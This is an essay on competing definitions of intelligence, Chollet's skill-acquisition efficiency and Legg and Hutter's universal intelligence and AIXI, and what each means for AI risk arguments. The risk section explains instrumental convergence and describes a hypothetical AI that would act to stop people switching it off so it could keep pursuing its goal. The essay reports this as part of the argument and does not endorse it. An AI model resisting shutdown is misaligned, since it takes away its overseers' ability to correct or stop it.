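# What counts as intelligence, learning efficiency or skill, and what the choice means for AI risk

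## What the definitions disagree about

Intelligence has no standard definition in psychology or artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in the two fields have proposed dozens, and nearly all of them draw on the same few ideas: doing something well, doing many different things well, and learning to do new things. These abilities tend to go together in people, so one word is enough in everyday speech, but machines often have one without the others. The choice of definition matters for AI risk because the best-known argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity uses the word "intelligence" in its premises.

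People who agree on every fact about a computer program can still disagree about how intelligent it is, because they define intelligence differently. Suppose a program beats every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else. If intelligence is skill, the program is very intelligent, at least at Go. If intelligence is a breadth of skills, it is narrowly intelligent at best. If intelligence is a way of getting skills, its victories don't settle the matter, because the answer also depends on how much about Go the engineers built in and how much practice the program needed to learn the rest.

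Nobody is born knowing chess, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out, so a person who plays it superbly must have learned it, with an ability that would have let them learn much else. We can't infer the same general ability from a machine's skill at chess.

A system can also have a wide range of skills without being able to learn. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes a "big-switch" design, in which a robot recognises whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and then runs the matching program. Such a robot could have as many skills as its builders were willing to program, but it could not learn a new one.

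### Tasks, skills and learners

Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing these things comes from Chollet. He defines a task as anything that presents situations, accepts responses and scores them, such as a game of Go or a pile of photographs to sort. Skill is how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. Formally, it is the average score over all the ways the test could have gone. A prior is task-relevant information the system has before it starts learning the task, and experience is relevant new information it receives while learning.

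Chollet counts only relevant priors, so a botanical encyclopaedia in a Go program's memory does not add to its prior for Go. Similarly, he counts experience only while the learner is still getting something useful from it. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten of a hundred lessons, he counts only those ten, but he counts all hundred for a slow learner that needed them.

Chollet also separates the learner, which is the process that acquires a skill, from its trained product, which is the fixed program that results. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Its learner is the training procedure together with the network's starting state, and its product is the network after training, with its numbers frozen. He attributes skill to the product and intelligence to the learner. On his view, a question about the Go program's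 intelligence may be about the wrong thing, since people play against the product. He compares a program that merely encodes an engineer's solution to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

The separation is a device for measurement, and Chollet warns against reading too much into it. A child keeps learning while taking a school test, so the product of that learning is never fixed. Some machines also learn during a test, which makes it harder to say whether the test has measured the learning process or its product.

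That leaves generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those met before, which Chollet divides into grades. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position does not generalise at all, because it never meets a position it hasn't covered. An image classifier that has trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs and then sorts new ones shows local generalisation. A domestic robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones, and in 2019 Chollet found it only in humans and possibly some other species.

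It also matters to whom a situation is new. An engineer may foresee a situation the program has never encountered and code the right response in advance. The program then appears to adapt, although the engineer worked out the response. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers, and regards the latter as the better test.

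### Algorithmic complexity

Measuring how large a prior is, or how far a test departs from practice, requires a unit of information. The formal definitions of intelligence take this unit from algorithmic complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

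A very short program can print "01" five hundred times, producing a string of 1,000 digits. Tossing a coin 1,000 times and recording heads as 0 and tails as 1 gives a string of the same length, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it, because there is no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain the digits themselves. The repeating string therefore has much lower complexity than the random one.

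Most strings are random in this sense. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs of under 990 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. The digits of pi look random, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

The choice of programming language affects a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, since a program in one language can include a translator for another. A worse difficulty is that no general method finds the shortest program. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that proving a candidate to be the shortest, or close to it, is an unsolvable problem. A short program therefore usually gives only an upper limit on the string's complexity.

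Chollet's theory relies mainly on a relative version of the measure, the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another as input. The coin-toss string written backwards is as complex as the original, but anyone who has the original needs only a one-line program to produce it. The same measure can compare a strong Go program with a learner's starting state. If a few lines of code can turn the starting state into the Go program, the learner began with most of the answer, and Chollet assigns it a large prior. Legg and Hutter (2007) use complexity differently in *Universal Intelligence*, giving simpler environments more weight when they add up an agent's successes.

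### An old disagreement

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, defined the field in 1968 as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition sets no condition on how the machine does the tasks, so many systems qualify. Hernández-Orallo observes that machines surpassed people at calculation in the nineteenth century, and that the field has succeeded largely by building systems that solve such tasks without being intelligent.

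Chollet contrasts Minsky's view with a definition that he presents as a paraphrase of John McCarthy, another founder of AI: AI is the making of machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. The two ideas do differ, but the attribution is shaky, because the wording is Hernández-Orallo's and he offered it expressly as a step beyond McCarthy. McCarthy himself defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which does not mention novelty. He also did not treat intelligence as a yes-or-no matter. He thought it involved many mechanisms, some of which AI had discovered, and he was willing to call a program that performs impressively with well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent", which would be a fourth answer to the question about Go.

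The idea of a machine that learns is as old as the field of AI. Alan Turing compared a child's brain to a blank notebook in 1950. But according to Chollet, the idea was largely neglected until the 1980s, and many AI textbooks before then did not mention learning.

Psychologists had meanwhile drawn a similar distinction within human intelligence. They have known since Charles Spearman's work in the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and many of them explain this by a single general factor. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to deal flexibly with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person builds up over time. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallised intelligence because they have had less time to learn. Legg and Hutter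 regard these as two distinct notions of intelligence. They add that most standard tests measure what a person can do now, so someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may score badly.

Legg and Hutter think that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how much time is allowed for solving a problem. If it must be solved at once, the adult's experience matters most. If there is unlimited time, almost no intelligence is needed, because trying one solution after another will eventually succeed. Between these extremes, they settle on the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. This is closer to the learning view than their own definition, which is about success, would suggest.

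That definition reads, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." It has become the standard summary of the field, partly because of the survey that accompanies it. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and picks out three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments.

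This may not show much consensus. The sentence had already appeared in their paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* a year before the survey, so it did not come from the survey. *Universal Intelligence* derives it from ten definitions chosen because they take a similar perspective. The larger collection is more varied. It includes Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity", which doesn't mention present success, and Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems", which doesn't mention learning.

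Chollet finds both skill and learning in Legg and Hutter's definition. "Achieve goals" refers to skill, and "a wide range of environments" refers to generality and, by implication, to learning, since no agent could know every environment in advance. Legg and Hutter agree, and see no need to mention learning separately because an agent that could not learn would do badly in many environments. But they value learning because it leads to success, while Chollet counts success as evidence of intelligence only after subtracting what the system was given. The same machine could therefore be judged intelligent under one definition and not under the other.

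### The argument about risk

Much of the current interest in these definitions comes from a fear about where AI research leads. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument from the literature as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go together with any goals.

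Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction. A superintelligence is usually defined as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. The first premise rests partly on a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good: a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore produce still better ones.

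The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He pairs this thesis with another, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, because these help with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon do not list convergence as a premise, but it helps explain why anyone should fear an AI that only wants to count sand. The AI could not keep counting if people switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent them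 from doing so.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His thesis applies whether the agent acquired that skill from a few examples or from a vast amount of training. The first premise, however, seems to require something like human intelligence, only more of it. Whether one meaning can serve for both the thesis and the premise is disputed.

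### How to judge a definition

Neither Chollet nor Legg and Hutter claim that theirs is the only correct definition, and it is hard to see what would show that a definition was correct. Definitions can still be better or worse for a purpose. One test is whether a definition matches how people use the word. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Most people would take that as a reason to look for another measure. But usage is a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. Chollet notes that people seldom call a market or an octopus's camouflage intelligent, however flexible and effective they are, because neither looks human enough.

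The definitions also differ in how easily intelligence can be measured. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which makes it measurable by definition. The formal definitions are harder to apply because they rely on a measure of complexity that nobody can compute in general, so any practical test has to approximate them.

Finally, the definitions differ in what they help to predict. IQ scores became respected largely because they predicted how children would do at school. Bostrom similarly chose his definition of intelligence because he considered it the most relevant for predicting what different kinds of systems would do.

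Assessing risk mainly means predicting what an AI system could do. The best evidence of whether a system could break into a company's network tomorrow is its skill at breaking into similar networks, and it hardly matters whether it acquired that skill from a hundred examples or a hundred million. If the company switches to defences that neither the system nor its developers have seen, past skill becomes a weaker guide, and it matters more how quickly the system learns from a few failed attempts.

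## Intelligence as efficiency in turning information into skill

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Older definitions also equate intelligence with the ability to learn. Legg and Hutter's collection includes Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" and a similar definition by the psychologist W. F. Dearborn, "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". The AI researcher Roger Schank wrote, "Intelligence means getting better over time." But on Schank's definition, a program that improves after ten lessons and a program that improves only after ten million are both intelligent. Chollet added a measure of how much experience the learner needed and how much it already knew.

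### Buying skill

He thought this was necessary because developers can give a program skill without making it any better at learning. One way is to build in priors. If an engineer works out how to answer a certain kind of IQ-test question and writes the method as a program, the program will answer those questions well, but nobody would expect it to answer any others. Chollet thinks most people now accept this about hand-written programs. It is less obvious that developers can also give a program skill this way by using data.

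His example is a program that keeps a lookup table. During training, it stores each situation it meets with the right response. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and gives the same response. The program learns, and it generalises slightly, since a new situation doesn't have to match a stored one exactly. But how far it generalises depends only on its rule for judging similarity, which doesn't change as the table grows. With enough entries, such a program could still "solve" any video game, because developers can generate as much practice as they like and fill the table until every situation that might arise is close to a stored one.

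Outside games, this can take a very large amount of data. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a neural network to learn to drive from examples alone. He accepts this approach when skill is the only goal, as in building a good chess program, but objects to treating the result as evidence of a more general ability. A program that started with the answer or had seen nearly every case can get the same high score as one that worked the answer out from a few examples.

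### Priors and experience

To tell these programs apart, Chollet measures priors and experience in a common unit, the length of a computer program. In his set-up, a learner trains on a task and then produces a fixed program, which is then tested. The tester sets a threshold, the level of skill at which the program counts as having solved the task. Chollet uses the shortest program that reaches this threshold, S, as his reference point. H(S) is the algorithmic complexity of S in bits, and H(S | X) is its complexity relative to an input X.

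The learner's priors are then

P = (H(S) − H(S | L₀)) / H(S)

where L₀ is the learner in its starting state. If S is 100 digits long, and a 90-digit program can produce it from L₀, then the starting state supplies 10 of the 100 digits and P is 0.1.

For experience, Chollet looks at each step of training and asks how much the new data could reduce what is still missing:

experience at step t = H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dataₜ)

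Here Lₜ is the learner at that step. He adds up the steps and divides by H(S) to get E. Each step counts for the information a perfect learner could have got from it, even if the actual learner didn't. If a learner fails to learn from a lesson, the same information counts again when the lesson is repeated, so E, unlike P, can exceed 1.

### Generalisation difficulty

Chollet also wants to know how far the test departs from the training. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Then

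GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

If T also passes the test, GD is 0, because nothing needs to change. If T is no help at all in producing S, GD is 1. (Chollet's verbal definition describes GD as the fraction of S that T explains, but his equation gives the fraction that T leaves unexplained, and the rest of his discussion fits the equation.)

He illustrates this with points on a line. In training, a program learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the answer of the nearer one would have been right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The lookup table uses the same nearest-neighbour method, so even Chollet's example of weak generalisation can outperform the shortest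 rule.

That seems to go against Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest account of past data is usually the best guide to new data. Chollet replies that the simplest rule for the past leaves out anything the past did not require, some of which may be useful later. In his example, a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have earned the most sweets so far would be poorly prepared for the years ahead.

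GD in this form ignores whatever the developers built in, so a test can count as difficult even if the engineers foresaw it and coded the right responses. In his main formula, Chollet therefore uses a second version, which he calls developer-aware:

GD = H(S | T, L₀) / H(S)

The starting state is now available along with T, so anything useful that the developers put there in advance lowers the difficulty.

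### The conversion ratio

One task contributes the following to a learner's intelligence:

value × skill × GD / (P + E)

Skill is the threshold level for the task, and value is a weight for how much reaching that level matters. The same learner might go through many courses of training, which Chollet calls curricula, so he weights each curriculum's GD / (P + E) by its probability and adds up the results. A curriculum that fails to bring the learner up to the threshold adds nothing. Chollet then averages over all the tasks in the scope. A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the learner could reach on each task.

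Chollet describes intelligence as "in a way, a conversion rate" between information about some situations and the ability to perform well in many future ones. He wants this definition to be useful to researchers trying to build flexible systems, and does not claim it is the "one true" definition. He quotes the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

Skill scores low on the formula when it comes from built-in answers or huge amounts of training data. Building in the answer raises P, and it lowers the developer-aware GD because the starting state already contains most of S. Training on huge amounts of data raises E. It may also lower GD, because when the training covers nearly everything in the test, a program that is perfect in training will nearly pass the test.

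For example, suppose S is 100 digits long, and value and skill both equal 1. A fast learner starts with 10 digits' worth of priors and hears one lesson worth 40 digits, and its GD is 0.5. A slow learner has the same priors but needs to hear the lesson six times and learns nothing until the sixth, so its E is 6 × 0.4, or 2.4. A hard-coded program has no training but starts with 95 of the 100 digits. Only 5 digits are missing, so its GD is at most 0.05.

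| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hard-coded program | 0.95 | 0 | at most 0.05 | about 0.05 at most |

All three pass the test with the same skill, but the fast learner scores five times as high as the slow one and about twenty times as high as the hard-coded program.

The fast learner can pass even though its P and E add up to only 0.5, half of the information in S, because S is just the shortest program that passes and the learner may find a different one. Chollet says that a learner need not be able to produce the shortest solution. It might find a longer program that works equally well, and having that program is not necessarily enough to work out the shortest one. The hard-coded program also passes with less than the whole of S.

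The scores also depend on reliability. If the fast learner reached the threshold in only half of its possible courses of training, with the same figures whenever it succeeded, its score would drop from 1.0 to 0.5. Teaching affects the scores too. With a clearer lesson, the slow learner might catch on at the second hearing, which would lower E to 0.8 and raise its score from 0.2 to about 0.56. Chollet accepts this and says that better curricula lead a system to express more intelligence, but it means that a learner's score partly reflects how well it was taught.

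Researchers who borrow the definition usually leave out the algebra. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) write in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* that if two agents learn a task equally well, the more intelligent one needed less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage. They point out that chimpanzees can learn to use sign language, but much more slowly than people do, and conclude that chimpanzees are less intelligent, at least in that domain. Such comparisons are difficult because people may be born with more priors for language than chimpanzees, and comparing learning speeds alone would miss this.

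### Why the tasks are human ones

Averaging over tasks requires choosing which tasks to include. Chollet argues that no learner can be good at every conceivable problem, so the set has to be limited. He bases his choice on human life, and defends it by comparing intelligence with physical fitness.

To measure how fit people are, we could give them a range of tests, such as a sprint, a marathon, a swim and some sit-ups. Chollet expects that people who did well on one would tend to do well on the others, so we could speak of a general fitness factor, much as psychologists speak of general intelligence. But this would not mean that a very fit person could cope with any physical environment, since human bodies are not adapted to the surface of Venus or to most of the universe. Still, they are versatile enough that people use them to climb Everest and play basketball, although they evolved for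 running on the African savannah.

Chollet thinks human minds follow the same pattern. They can handle far more than the problems that shaped them, but they are still specialised. For instance, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are also very good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, less good in three, and hardly able to do it in four.

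Chollet concludes that "general" intelligence is always general over some scope, and that human tasks are the only scope we can now assess meaningfully. His argument is practical, and he allows that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and be valuable. Legg and Hutter's universal measure has no such restriction. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, also reject it, although they share Chollet's view that intelligence creates skills and is separate from them. They would accept any goal in any world, as long as someone can measure how far the system achieved it. They propose testing systems in worlds unknown to them, such as a simulated Mars, where the system must learn to operate a robot body and then build housing for astronauts, or a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. They worry that if researchers stick to human tasks, developers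 will build in human assumptions and the tests will end up measuring skill again.

Pfister and Jud acknowledge that some assumptions are unavoidable, because no algorithm can learn anything in a world without regularities. The more an algorithm assumes, the better it does in worlds that fit the assumptions and the worse it does elsewhere. So their scope also favours certain learners, those that assume little, while Chollet's favours learners that assume roughly what people do.

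*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Chollet that human intelligence is specialised, but calls his definition inconsistent because he describes an ability as "general" when by his own account it is general only "in a limited sense". His formula works the same way for any scope and doesn't need the word "general", so this objection doesn't affect it. The paper's own proposal also keeps most of his idea. It calls for AI that can learn to surpass people at anything important they do and fill gaps where people have no ability, and it would judge that AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks.

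### Can anyone calculate it?

P, E and GD all depend on shortest programs, which no general method can find. Chollet knows this and mentions using a computable approximation. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, argues that a more basic problem is that GD can depend heavily on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes algorithmic complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and GD is a ratio. In his example, GD is 1/100 in one language. In another, every complexity is a million digits greater, so GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1. The same task is therefore rated very easy in the first language and almost as hard as possible in the second.

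The same switch would change the ranking of the three example systems. Every GD would round to 1. The digits counted in P and E would not change, because they are differences and the extra million cancels out. The ranking would then depend only on how many digits each system started with or received. The fast learner would still come first, with 50, but the hard-coded program would come second, with 95, ahead of the slow learner, with 250.

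A language in which every program is a million digits longer is an artificial case, and Gurevich grants that researchers could in principle agree on a language with as little built in as possible. Even then, he notes, no program can estimate these complexities to within any guaranteed margin of error. He concludes that the mathematics inspired Chollet's approach but is not its foundation. He still finds it hard to deny that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence, though he doubts that it is the whole of intelligence.

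Chollet's practical advice relies little on the mathematics. Because researchers can rarely measure priors in full, he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar ones. The tester should choose tasks that all the systems can learn and a skill level they can all reach, then see which gets there with the least experience. With priors roughly equal, the comparison reduces to sample efficiency, which researchers can measure by counting examples or hours of practice. This works well for two similar programs but is much harder for a person and a machine, because nobody has a complete list of what people are born knowing.

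Gurevich also reports that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what real phenomenon Chollet's model captures. A measure can be well defined without corresponding to anything of interest. Chollet has suggested a way to test this for at least GD, which is to estimate GD for many puzzles and check whether people find the high-scoring ones harder. He says a lack of correlation would count against his measure.

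### Who decides which tasks matter

The task values are subjective, as Chollet says, and they can determine which learner scores higher overall. Suppose one learner scores 1.0 on language tasks and 0.2 on navigation, while another scores 0.5 on both. If each kind of task has a weight of 0.5, the first learner scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5. If the weight on navigation is tripled to 1.5, the second scores higher, 1.0 to 0.8.

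The need to choose weights is only a limited objection to Chollet's definition, because any single score for performance on many tasks needs them. Counting every question on a test equally is also a choice of weights, and Chollet at least makes the choice visible. But "more intelligent" is then short for "more intelligent over these tasks, with these weights", and people who disagree about the weights could accept all the same measurements and rank the learners differently.

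Goldfeder and colleagues argue that intelligence is easier to test when it is defined as learning. Testing the ability to do things takes an endless list of things to do, they say, whereas learning has an obvious measure in the speed of adaptation. But someone still has to choose what the system should adapt to, because it may adapt quickly to one new task and slowly to another. Their own definition covers anything "important", which leaves that choice open.

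In practice, testers can use only a small sample of tasks, which may be narrower than the scope it represents. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this concern about Chollet's approach. His best-known test consists of abstract puzzles, so it may measure only an aptitude for that class of puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something real. That is a fair answer about failure, but it doesn't establish what a system has shown by passing.

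### Experts, adults and children

The formula's strangest consequence may be that experts score badly on their own subject. A chess grandmaster who takes a chess test has a P close to 1 and a GD close to 0, and so scores almost nothing. Chollet acknowledges this. He holds that intelligence must involve learning, so a system that could already do the task when training began gets hardly any credit for doing it.

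The natural reply is that chess is the wrong task for measuring a grandmaster's intelligence, and that the tester should pick a game the grandmaster has never played. Alternatively, the tester could measure from childhood and count the years of learning chess as experience. In Chollet's formal set-up, a learner begins every task with only its built-in priors, but he says the set-up could be extended to learners that carry knowledge from one task to the next, as people do.

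The reply works for chess, but the formula still counts knowledge against the learner. Someone who speaks Spanish and Italian will probably learn Portuguese quickly. Most people would be inclined to admire this, while Chollet would attribute much of it to priors. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) makes a similar point about age. Studies have found that children learn better than adults. If intelligence is learning efficiency, it must therefore decline as people grow up, which Chen thinks clearly conflicts with what we mean by the word. It conflicts less with what psychologists call fluid intelligence, which excludes accumulated knowledge. The definition was supposed to settle whether knowledge ought to be part of intelligence or only a product of it, and whether the objection succeeds depends on the answer.

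Some of Chen's other objections don't apply to Chollet's version of the definition. Chen takes the definition to assume unlimited data, but Chollet divides by experience, so a learner that needs more data to reach the same skill scores lower. Chen also argues that the definition would rank machines far above people, because machines can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. But Chollet measures experience in information rather than hours, so reading quickly doesn't raise a machine's score.

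Chen makes a stronger point about learning curves. One student may learn quickly at first and slow down after mastering 90% of a subject, while another starts slowly but overtakes the first near the end. Chollet's formula measures how much information a learner used to reach a set threshold, so it does not assume a constant rate of learning, contrary to what Chen suggests. But which student counts as more intelligent then depends on the threshold. The first may be ahead at 80% and the second at 99%.

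One option is to treat performance and learning efficiency separately, as *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) does. On its definition, a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, is intelligent in any domain where it reliably gives correct answers, even if it can no longer learn anything. Chollet's ratio then measures learning efficiency as a separate dimension. Pfister and Jud reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to create skills, but they observe that skill and intelligence can substitute for each other where all the conditions are known. A factory robot can manage on skill alone as long as nothing changes, and it needs intelligence only when it meets a situation for which it has no skill.

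### Computing power and time

Chollet's main formula gives the same score to two learners that pass the same test with the same priors and experience, even if one needs a second of computation and the other spends a year searching through trillions of candidate programs.

He deliberately left out several other kinds of efficiency that he says researchers might want to include: the computing power needed to train a system or run what it produces, the time it takes, the energy it uses, and the risks it runs while gathering experience. A penalty for any of these could be added to the formula. He concentrated on information because he thought it was the most useful focus for AI research at the time, and because a learner that needs less information will often use less energy and take fewer risks too.

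Other researchers think limited resources belong in the definition itself. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) breaks the last phrase into three conditions. The system has finite storage and processing, must be open to tasks nobody specified before it was built, and has to work in real time. Adapting, in Wang's sense, includes dividing limited resources among unlimited demands. The learner that searches for a year would therefore do badly if it needed the answer today, however few examples it used.

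*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) takes the same position. It defines intelligence as a capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness, always within finite energy, time and memory. It also argues that containing many states does not by itself make a large random table intelligent, which is close to what Chollet wanted to show with his lookup table. But the definition does not specify how to weigh the resources against each other, so it cannot be used to decide which of two systems is more intelligent when one saves time and the other saves energy.

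Pfister and Jud define an agent as more intelligent the wider the range of goals and worlds it can handle, the more efficiently it does so, and the less knowledge it needs. By knowledge they mean all the information an agent has, including its skills, whereas Chollet counts only what is relevant to the task. Pfister and Jud were responding to o3, an OpenAI model that did very well on Chollet's puzzles at an estimated cost of up to $3,460 each. They attribute the result to massive trial and error with known operations, and argue that this works only where a system can check its answers before committing to one. It would not work for operating a coffee machine, for example, because pressing the wrong buttons spoils the drink.

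The objection gives a good reason to count failed attempts as well as examples, since in much of life each attempt takes time or other resources. Turning it into a measure is harder. Nobody can calculate Chollet's exact formula, and Pfister and Jud do not yet have a formula. They admit that they have not specified how to quantify efficiency or diversity, or how to weigh one against the other.

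## Intelligence as success at goals across environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results. Their measure, universal intelligence, adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate. It does not penalize the agent for what it knew at the start or how much computing power it used. The measure has an exact formula, but nobody can calculate it because it relies on algorithmic complexity, as Chollet's measure does.

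### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action and the fallen coins are the observation. The reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and switches to a better guess.

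Legg and Hutter use rewards because the agent needs a way to find out what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit the agent to that one goal, and explaining it in words would work only for agents that understand language. Animal trainers solve the same problem with treats. In a narrow sense, the agent's goal is always to collect reward. But the environment determines what earns the reward, so the same agent can face a chess game, a maze and a logic puzzle in turn.

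The agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there, averaged over anything that happens by chance. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. Universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment and K(μ) is the algorithmic complexity of that environment in bits. The sum runs over all the computable environments that respect the limit on reward. They may involve chance, as long as a program can work out the probabilities.

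Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, which they consider part of intelligent behaviour. When an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer earns no marks. With more weight on simple environments, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

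A complex environment need not be a difficult one, although people often think of intelligence as the ability to handle complexity. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with an intricate structure in which the agent gets the full reward whatever it does. No agent could easily predict what it would see there, but even an agent that did nothing would succeed.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there were only two environments, a card game with a complexity of 10 bits and a maze with a complexity of 3 bits. A specialist earns 1 in the card game and 0 in the maze. A generalist earns 0.6 in both. Their totals are

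specialist: (1/1,024 × 1) + (1/8 × 0) ≈ 0.001

generalist: (1/1,024 × 0.6) + (1/8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.076

The generalist scores more than 70 times as high, although the specialist plays cards perfectly. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score very low.

Legg and Hutter also use the measure to rank some simple agents. In one example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can spend each round resting for a small reward or climbing for none. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round and gets a reward many times larger. An agent that looks only one round ahead will rest, apart from the occasional random climb, while an agent that adds up the next two rewards will climb. The agent that plans ahead can do everything the short-sighted one can and more, so it generally has higher universal intelligence. The formula has no term for planning, but planning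 raises an agent's score by helping it collect reward in some environments. They think most of the abilities people associate with intelligence get into the measure this way.

### How much learning speed counts

Learning is one of these abilities. An agent that works out a game's rules in ten rounds can start winning in the eleventh, while one that needs a thousand rounds misses most of the reward it could have earned by then. Legg and Hutter say their measure therefore tests how quickly an agent learns from data.

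But learning speed counts only to the extent that it increases reward. In another of their examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 rounds, the quick agent has about 900 and the explorer has 936. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards matter compared with late ones. Legg and Hutter leave this weighting to each environment, since an environment whose total reward is limited has to divide it between early and late rounds.

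An agent that knows the rules in advance can also collect the early rewards, and the measure gives it full credit. Chollet's formula would count that knowledge as a prior and lower the score. Legg and Hutter's definition also ignores how much computing power an agent uses, though they think efficiency is an important aim for AI research. They note that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

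This leaves them open to an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Most people would hesitate to call such a machine intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works. If it succeeds in a huge range of environments, it has the ability they set out to measure, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. Their behavioural account defines intelligence by outward performance alone. It is consistent, but it doesn't distinguish, as Chollet does, between working out an answer and already having it.

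### AIXI

Hutter had described the agent with the highest possible score before he and Legg published the measure. It is called AIXI, and the measure grew out of his work on it. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version of AIXI that fits in a single line of mathematics. In words, it works like this:

1. Consider every program that could be running the environment, and discard those that don't fit what has happened so far.
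2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so that shorter programs count for more.
3. For each action now available, work out the total future reward to expect, averaging over the remaining programs and assuming the best possible choices later on.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total, see what happens, and start again.

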